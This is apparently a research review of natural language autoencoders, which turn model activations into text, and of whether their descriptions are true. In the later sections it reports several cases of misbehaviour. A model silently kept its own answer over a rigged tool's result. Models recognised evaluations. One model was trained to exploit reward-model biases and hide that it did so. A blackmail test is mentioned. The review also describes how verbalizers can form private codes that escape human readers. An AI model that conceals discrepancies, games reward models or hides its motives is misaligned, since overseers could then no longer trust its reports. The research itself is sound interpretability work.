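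The descriptions also became more informative on five tests for which the researchers knew what the activation should contain. In one test, the target model reads about thirty multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked. The marked option is either always right or always wrong, and the test is whether the description reveals which. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification test.

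These tests have the same weakness as the questions about currencies and athletes in Li and colleagues' study. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, so they use the tests only to compare verbalizers with one another. The results also give a reason not to compare target models by FVE, since the Opus 4.6 verbalizer had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tests.

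Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give better evidence that the descriptions can add information. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period a book dates from, and an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations apparently held information that the model couldn't report when asked. A stronger model might not need the descriptions, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

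Bazzani and Mossing also found that reconstruction and usefulness can come apart. Over the first 100 training steps, all their tests improved. Over the next 400, the FVE kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period. They also mentioned a plausible method less often when the model had solved a mathematics problem without writing out its working. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may lose its place to information that matters more for reconstruction, much as the test counts for only a tenth of the score in the example above. (Their changes to the training recipe improved several other tests but did not remove this problem.)

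The share of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split each description into claims, check them against the text, and sort them by how specific they were. According to the Alignment Forum post, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named an entity, and 24% of claims about specific details.

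Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. For a rhyme about a rabbit, it quoted a line that wasn't there, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs. This helps with errors that vary between descriptions, but not with consistent ones.

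Writing quality declined steadily. Apart from the penalty, nothing in the training rewarded good writing.

### Tests for a private code

If the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, rewording a description should destroy part of the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result for one of the released systems. When an unrelated model rewrote a description, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from a different activation's description.

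These results rule out a code that depends on exact wording or the order of the points, but the sentences could still be false. For example, if a verbalizer always reverses its claims about whether the model is treating a text as a test, a French translation preserves the reversed claim, and the reconstructor can still use it.

Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. One summarised the description in two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this because both rewrites remove information. That's a fair explanation for the summaries. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so if removing contradictions makes the reconstruction worse, some of the false claims may contain information that the reconstructor uses. For example, two incompatible guesses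 at a quotation might together convey the style of the text better than either alone.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The pattern was noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. But the pattern does suggest that the verbalizer wasn't systematically reversing its claims, because deleting a reversed claim would worsen the reconstruction as much as deleting a true one.

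Deleting related falsehoods makes the reconstruction worse, which may also help explain why training didn't make false claims rarer. Naming the wrong Korean source still indicates that the text is about Korean history. A true but vaguer phrase would be better for a human reader, but it might improve the reconstruction less.

### Identifying a state without describing it

All the claims in the deletion test were about the text. People who use these descriptions to audit a model usually want to know what the model is doing with the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score can't show whether claims about what the model is doing are true.

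Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may give the reconstructor everything it needs, in which case deleting the second part would not lower the score. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it is rewarded for moving the guess closer to the original, whether or not it is true. If the verbalizer had instead written that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would fall only as far as the new words moved the guess away from the original. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness's description can pick out a suspect without showing what the suspect did.

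One way to test a description of an internal state is to change the state and check whether the model's output changes as the description predicts. In one study, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the feature had not represented Texas, the replacement would probably have had some other effect. A reconstruction score does not compare what a description predicts with what the model does.

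I think the central argument is correct, and the example with dogs and cats is a simple proof that a description can allow perfect reconstruction and still be false about whether the model is treating the text as a test. But a score can still be correlated with truth without guaranteeing it. The reconstructor started as a model that reads ordinary English, and its warm start paired activations with mostly sensible summaries, so true descriptions of a model's processing might lead to better reconstructions on average. Šekrst and Geld accept something like this for claims about the text, saying that true ones tend to lie closest to the activation. For claims about processing, the deletion test provides no evidence either way.

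Training also doesn't require a description to rule out rival accounts of the same activation. Denamganaï contrasts this training with games in which the listener must pick the right candidate from several. In the released system, the reconstructor favoured a true description over one with a single altered claim only 60% of the time.

A belief score would not automatically solve this problem, because someone would have to include the model's purposes among the speaker states and know which one was correct.

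Part of Šekrst and Geld's criticism concerns presentation. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". In it, Anthropic also says that explanations can be wrong and that it tries to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is sound advice where independent methods exist, but that such methods are often missing in the cases that matter most, such as a production model with a hidden goal.

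### Editing a description to change what the model does

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did carry out tests of the kind that Šekrst and Geld ask for. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. It normally ended the next line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation:

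$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers. The intervention worked roughly half the time. Some other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

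The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this experiment. The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply make the model more likely to write about mice. In another experiment, the edit did not mention the desired answer. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a change in a random direction. However, the set-up is fragile, and the original preference for even numbers did not seem to appear through Anthropic's public interface.

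Unlike paraphrasing, these edits can detect whether the verbalizer and reconstructor have swapped the meanings of two words. If they used "reward" to mean penalty and vice versa, changing one word to the other would have pushed the model towards even numbers. So the results are evidence that the reconstructor gives at least these words their ordinary English meanings.

These results are weaker evidence that the original description was true. The researchers built each change from two pieces of text, and a false description with the same words swapped might have produced a similar difference. They could check this by making the same edit to an invented description, or by applying the change at a point where the verbalizer doesn't mention a rabbit. The evidence is stronger for the rhyme because earlier work had already found by other means that Haiku 3.5 considers "rabbit" at the end of the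 first line.

Šekrst and Geld also note that the support comes from observing the model's output rather than from the reconstruction score, because a wrong word that pointed to the same activation would have scored just as high. They argue that adding the difference in the reward experiment may work much like telling the model that even numbers are penalised. The result would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output.

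### What the other checks confirm

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its Russian reply, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers examined five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. The finding supports the claim that the model represented the language early, and it identifies a likely cause. It doesn't settle whether the model had concluded, as the descriptions stated, that the user was a non-native speaker.

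In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to an output. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive. The graph supports the descriptions' account of where 491 came from but does not test their references to deception.

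The largest set of checks concerns evaluation awareness, or signs that a model recognises a situation as a test. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real Claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to their use in training. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 real transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. On seven of the 16 evaluations, the rate exceeded 5% even though the model never mentioned being tested.

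The measure changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format could respond the same way, so these checks don't show that the model believes it is being tested. The percentages also aren't estimates of belief. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the measure detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

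The best evidence that descriptions can get a model's motives right comes from a test on a model whose motive the researchers already knew. Other researchers had trained this model, a version of Haiku 3.5, to exploit known biases in the reward models that grade AI systems, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the motive behind habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the verbalizer and less than 3% without it. In successful runs, the descriptions often labelled the odd behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

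This shows that the method can produce a true claim about why a model acts as it does, although the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The claim may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the activation, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, which had learned about the biases from invented documents. But the verbalizer mentioned the biases most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, where earlier research had found related features, and this is some evidence that it drew on the activations. A verbalizer for a later layer named individual habits but not the motive behind them. The source of the claim may not matter to an auditor looking for leads, but it matters to one who wants to know whether the motive was active in a particular response.

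Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two parts of a description in separate fields, so that readers can tell which part the reconstruction score supports. Claims about what a state does would count as hypotheses until tested. To test a claim, a researcher would edit the clause that states it and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the clause. If it changes, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the model behaves as the clause predicts.

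## Changing the words and measuring what the listener loses

Šekrst and Geld point out that the reconstruction score is computed by comparing activations, without checking any claims. In 2026, researchers ran several experiments to test how much falsehood a description can contain in practice and still score well. They started a verbalizer on deliberately false descriptions, replaced single claims with false ones, and tracked how useful descriptions were as training went on. The models were small, and most of the claims were about the text the model had been given, because researchers know the right answers there.

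### A verbalizer that started from falsehoods

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained verbalizers and reconstructors for Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model, in an experiment that Denamganaï discusses. They followed Anthropic's recipe and changed only the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start.

In the mildest version, every summary ended with the Roman senator Cato's line "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every description, but further training removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about the activation, so words that vary make better use of the space. Praise of Carthage mixed into the summaries lasted only a little longer, with 9% of descriptions still mentioning Carthage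 after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

False claims about the text survived much better. Here, Claude had to make every statement false but related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, which are Latin American textile pictures, it wrote that they originated in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Zhang and Turner compared the result with a control that used ordinary summaries. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text or the world, since nobody knows whether it is true of the activation.

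| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Training closed nearly all of the reconstruction gap but very little of the truth gap. The control also lost almost two thirds of its plausible claims while its reconstructions improved.

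Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in 1,000 descriptions from each system, and Denamganaï notes that the study doesn't address whether a language model is a valid judge of plausibility. An overly strict judge would lower all four percentages but probably wouldn't create an elevenfold difference between two systems it scored the same way. Strictness matters more for comparisons with other studies. The control's 7.6% is far below the figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 verbalizer, but that system described a much larger model and was judged by a different procedure.

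Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations for why false descriptions can work so well. One is that each description is partly true. Even when Claude was told to lie, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the activation comes from that word's position. A system whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67, nearly as high as the control.

The other explanation is that the false claims vary systematically with the text, like the reversed claims in the example with dogs and cats. Suppose there are ten equally common topics, and a verbalizer describes every text about dogs as being about baking, every text about baking as being about boats, and so on. Its claims are never true, but they convey all $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits about the topic. If it picked a wrong topic at random, each claim would rule out only the topic it named and convey $\log_2(10/9)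 = 0.15$ bits.

Both explanations could be right. One way to separate them would be to keep the final paragraph of each description and replace the rest with paragraphs about a different text. If the score hardly changed, the final paragraph would account for most of it.

A quick follow-up run replaced the summaries with the last 64 tokens of the text. The verbalizer was bad at quoting them and learned to write imitations instead. For a line from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it produced a solemn passage about friendship that ended, correctly, with "It will be better for". This system also reached 0.67. Ordinary descriptions, false descriptions and loose imitations all ended within 0.03 of one another.

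### Flipping one claim at a time

Starting from false summaries shows what the reward permits, but not which words the reconstructor uses in a system trained the ordinary way. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined this in a released system for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim in a description and rerunning the reconstructor.

The score in this study is based on the cosine between the original and the reconstructed activation, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Let $c$ be that cosine and $c_0$ the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other texts. The score is

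$$\tilde r = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

so 0 means no better than a mismatched pair and 1 means a perfect match in direction. If changing a claim lowers $\tilde r$ by more than a threshold, the reconstruction depends on that claim. Dingeto calls such a claim grounded, whether or not it is true.

The released system scored 0.84. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from the system's descriptions, and another replaced each with a false alternative. At a threshold of 0.05, the reconstruction depended on 2.1% of the claims, or about 32 of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share only to 4.2%.

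These figures are lower bounds, because the score can fail to react to a claim even when the activation contains the fact. Dingeto checked this by adding possible topics to descriptions and ranking them by the score. The ranking recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Repetition could also hide a fact, because if a description refers to Korea four times, changing one reference leaves three for the reconstructor to use.

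Denamganaï found a geometric reason for the weak reaction, also in a released system for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reconstruction normally misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras's theorem, which is accurate enough for angles this small, the new error is about

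$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} = 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

Making one claim in a description false increased the reconstructor's error by 0.06 degrees. In one example, the edit changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left the other eight claims alone. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

Whether the 2% is an underestimate matters if we want to know how many facts the activation contains. It matters less for what the verbalizer learns, since a reward that barely changes when a claim becomes false gives little reason to get that claim right. (Small differences can still add up over many training steps, so the pressure isn't necessarily zero.)

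Dingeto also changed the descriptions in other ways to find out what the score does depend on.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The score depends on the content words as a group, but hardly any specific claim is essential by itself. Dingeto concludes that the general subject accounts for the score. In support of this, simple classifiers trained on the activations recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18%, after subtracting the rate expected from guessing. Many of the facts in the descriptions therefore probably weren't in the activation, at least not in a form such a classifier could read, and the verbalizer made them up to fit the subject.

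Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. Both raised the reward, but the share of such claims in the audit stayed between 2.0% and 2.5%. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

### Private codes in stories with known answers

In real text, it is hard to tell an invented detail from a private code, so Dingeto built a setting in which every fact was known. A small eight-layer model learned to predict 120,000 short stories made from a template with five blanks, for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The verbalizer read an activation from a point where the story had mentioned the name, place and object but not the activity or ending. It still had to fill in all five, because its warm start used descriptions of complete stories.

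In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her at a market with a mirror, then painting, then finding a shell. This description scored 0.94.

Suppose the average cosine for mismatched pairs is 0.20. A score of 0.94 corresponds to a cosine of 0.952, since (0.952 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.94. One flip replaces "mirror" with another object. When the reconstructor runs again, the score falls to 0.83, a cosine of 0.864. The drop of 0.11 exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the reconstruction depends on "mirror", even though Mia has a compass. The table gives the results for all five words.

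| Word in the description | What the story has | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The one true word hardly mattered, and the most important word described something that hadn't happened yet. The template allows eight activities and eight endings, so those two blanks can carry up to 6 bits. The verbalizer can fill them correctly only by luck, but it can use them to pass other information about the activation to the reconstructor. "Paint" seems to have worked this way, much as "punk" did in the translation game.

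Private codes like these appeared in all five runs with standard training, three with the stories and two with a similar template about a marketplace. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to an independent reconstructor that had never read the verbalizer's output. For blanks that carried a code, the share of words that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

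The independent reconstructor still depended on true claims, so a general weakness at reading doesn't explain the fall. The pattern was also nearly the same when it had learned from differently worded templates.

Swapping in a new listener brings the reconstruction test closer to a belief score, because the new listener interprets the words by a convention the verbalizer did not help create. Together with a check against the source, the swap separates several kinds of claim that reconstruction alone would mix up.

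| Kind of claim | Changing it hurts the original reconstructor | Changing it hurts an independent one | True of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and used | yes | yes | yes |
| True but unused | no | no | yes |
| Private code | yes | hardly | no |
| Invented and unused | no | no | no |
| False but related to the subject | yes | yes | no |

The error in the last row is the hardest to catch. An independent reconstructor could learn as much from the wrong source on Korean history as the original reconstructor, so only a check against the text would reveal the error.

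Finding codes in the stories doesn't show that released systems have them. The template let the verbalizer vary almost nothing except the words in the blanks, and it required two words that the activation couldn't support. A verbalizer that writes ordinary English can leave such words out. Denamganaï found little sign of private wording in a released system, and cites a study by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer. The loss from the switch was equivalent to about 20% to 60% of what the systems had gained after the warm start. Some of that loss could come from private wording, and some from differences between the models.

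### Training the described model to be readable

Since changing the verbalizer's reward hadn't helped, Dingeto changed the model whose activations it describes. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers that try to read chosen facts from the model's activations during training. The model then learns to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, $\mathcal{L}_{\phi}$ is the classifiers' error on the chosen facts $y$, and $w$ is the weight on that error. The parameters $\theta$ belong to the described model, so its activations $h(\theta)$ change to make those facts easier to read. No text passes between the model and the classifiers, so a verbal code cannot develop.

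In the story setting, RECAP worked almost perfectly. New verbalizers, trained in the standard way on the altered models, stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared. For Mia's story, the new description put Mia in the forest with a compass, and changing any of these three facts lowered the score by about a third. The verbalizer still got the ending wrong, but the reconstruction didn't depend on the ending.

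The result was weaker for Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 160 million parameters. Dingeto chose 64 common content words and trained the model to keep track of which ones had occurred recently. The words the verbalizer reported were then correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the model. But the reconstruction still depended on many false words, so the training didn't eliminate codes.

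When a new classifier recovered the same share of the words as the verbalizers, about 80% of its reports were correct, compared with 44% to 63% of theirs. When used to check the verbalizer's claims, it ranked a true one above a false one 96% of the time, up from 82% without RECAP. The reconstruction score is a much less reliable check. Dingeto found that replacing a true word with a random false one lowered the score by 0.173, but the least damaging false word lowered it by only 0.022.

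Keeping track of the 64 words raised the language model's loss by 0.010 nats, which makes its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, about 1% higher. That increase was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, or 15% to 22% higher perplexity. The benefit fades if training continues without the extra classifiers. Most of it was gone within 250 steps, though applying the classifiers at every tenth step preserved much of it.

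The more basic limit is that someone has to choose the facts in advance. RECAP gave no advantage for content words just outside the chosen list. An auditor who already knows which facts matter can read them with a classifier and may not need a verbalizer. But free-form descriptions are appealing because they might mention something nobody thought to look for. RECAP also shows only that the activation contains a fact, and the model may not use it. When Dingeto altered the relevant activations, the model's behaviour barely changed.

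### Longer training and a reward for true claims

Bazzani and Mossing found that performance on their book and mathematics tests declined while reconstruction kept improving. This decline is an average over four versions of the recipe, each run three times for Qwen3-8B. But descriptions kept getting better at revealing a secret word that researchers had trained into a model, and performance on a test of misleading hints stayed flat.

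In the hint test, the question is whether a hint caused the model's wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may contain little information about this. That would explain the flat scores, but they don't test it directly.

Some words can be true and help the reconstructor but still be useless to an auditor. In another version, the verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens and had to describe the last one. Its longest word-for-word quotation averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary verbalizer. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. Copying could therefore produce most of the score without giving the auditor any new information.

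To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a judge's score to the reward for 50 extra steps at the end. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated each description from 1 to 9 after checking it against the text and four possible continuations. If $s$ is the rating, the addition to the reward is

$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

so a middling description gains nothing, and the best and worst gain or lose $\beta$. They set $\beta$ so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in the reward.

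This short phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the descriptions less often mentioned concepts that the researchers had injected into the model. The descriptions' vagueness score, also judged by Opus 4.8, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

Penalising false claims throughout training instead led to vaguer descriptions. One text announced an event in Cornell's Korean language programme. The ordinary verbalizer attributed it to student groups at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The verbalizer penalised throughout training described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is correct but would fit many other events.

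A penalty for false claims can favour vague wording. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false one loses 1 and silence earns nothing. A verbalizer that names the right university 28% of the time loses 0.44 points on average by naming one. If "a university" is right 90% of the time, saying that instead earns 0.8 points on average. Naming the university scores better than silence only if the verbalizer is right more than half the time.

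Bazzani and Mossing treat this vagueness as a loss of information, but I think whether it is one depends on what the activation contains. Suppose the activation leaves ten universities equally likely. If a reader takes "at Berkeley" to mean a 91% chance of Berkeley and 1% for each of the others, the reader's beliefs diverge by 2.67 bits from those the activation supports. If the reader takes "at a university" to mean that all ten are equally likely, the divergence is zero, so the vague phrase is the better translation. If the activation does identify Cornell, the vague phrase omits information that the activation contains. The translation reads the same in both cases, but training a classifier to identify the university from the activation would help to tell them apart. Dingeto's results suggest that many such details would be missing from the activation.

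The judge that gives the factuality reward cannot check claims about the model's inner state and is instructed to neither reward nor penalize them. The reward can therefore make descriptions of the text more reliable without doing the same for descriptions of the model's motives. Opus 4.8 both gave the reward and measured the accuracy afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge accepts.

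### What each design can detect

The table compares the experiments by what they can detect and where they rely on another language model's judgement.

| Experiment | Described model | Use of language models as judges | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warm start | Qwen2.5-7B | rating the claims | whether the reward turns false descriptions into true ones |
| Single flips on real text | Qwen2.5-7B | choosing and changing the claims | whether reconstruction depends on a particular claim |
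| Flips and swaps on stories | eight-layer model | none | private codes |
| Longer training and truth reward | Qwen3-8B | rating most of the tests and giving the reward | whether usefulness rises with reconstruction |

The story experiment has the most reliable labels but the least realistic language. On real text, the quality of the edits can bias the results in either direction. When Dingeto had one language model write the flips, only 68% of them changed just a single claim. The rest were mostly too large, and they made the reconstruction seem about seven times as dependent on specific claims. Dingeto's main results use edits from a different model, Gemma-4-12B, 99% of which were valid. In Denamganaï, many edits were too small. A judge confirmed that the meaning had changed in only 48% of the one-claim edits, because many replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "benefits" with "advantages".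 Counting those would have made the reconstructor seem less sensitive to truth than it is, so Denamganaï left them out.

None of these experiments reverses a claim about what the model intends and then checks the answer against a known intention. Denamganaï proposes creating the internal state by steering a model's activations towards a particular persona while leaving the conversation unchanged. The same text would then accompany two different known states, and someone who read only the conversation could only guess which was present. A description that reliably distinguished the two states would therefore have to draw on the activations.
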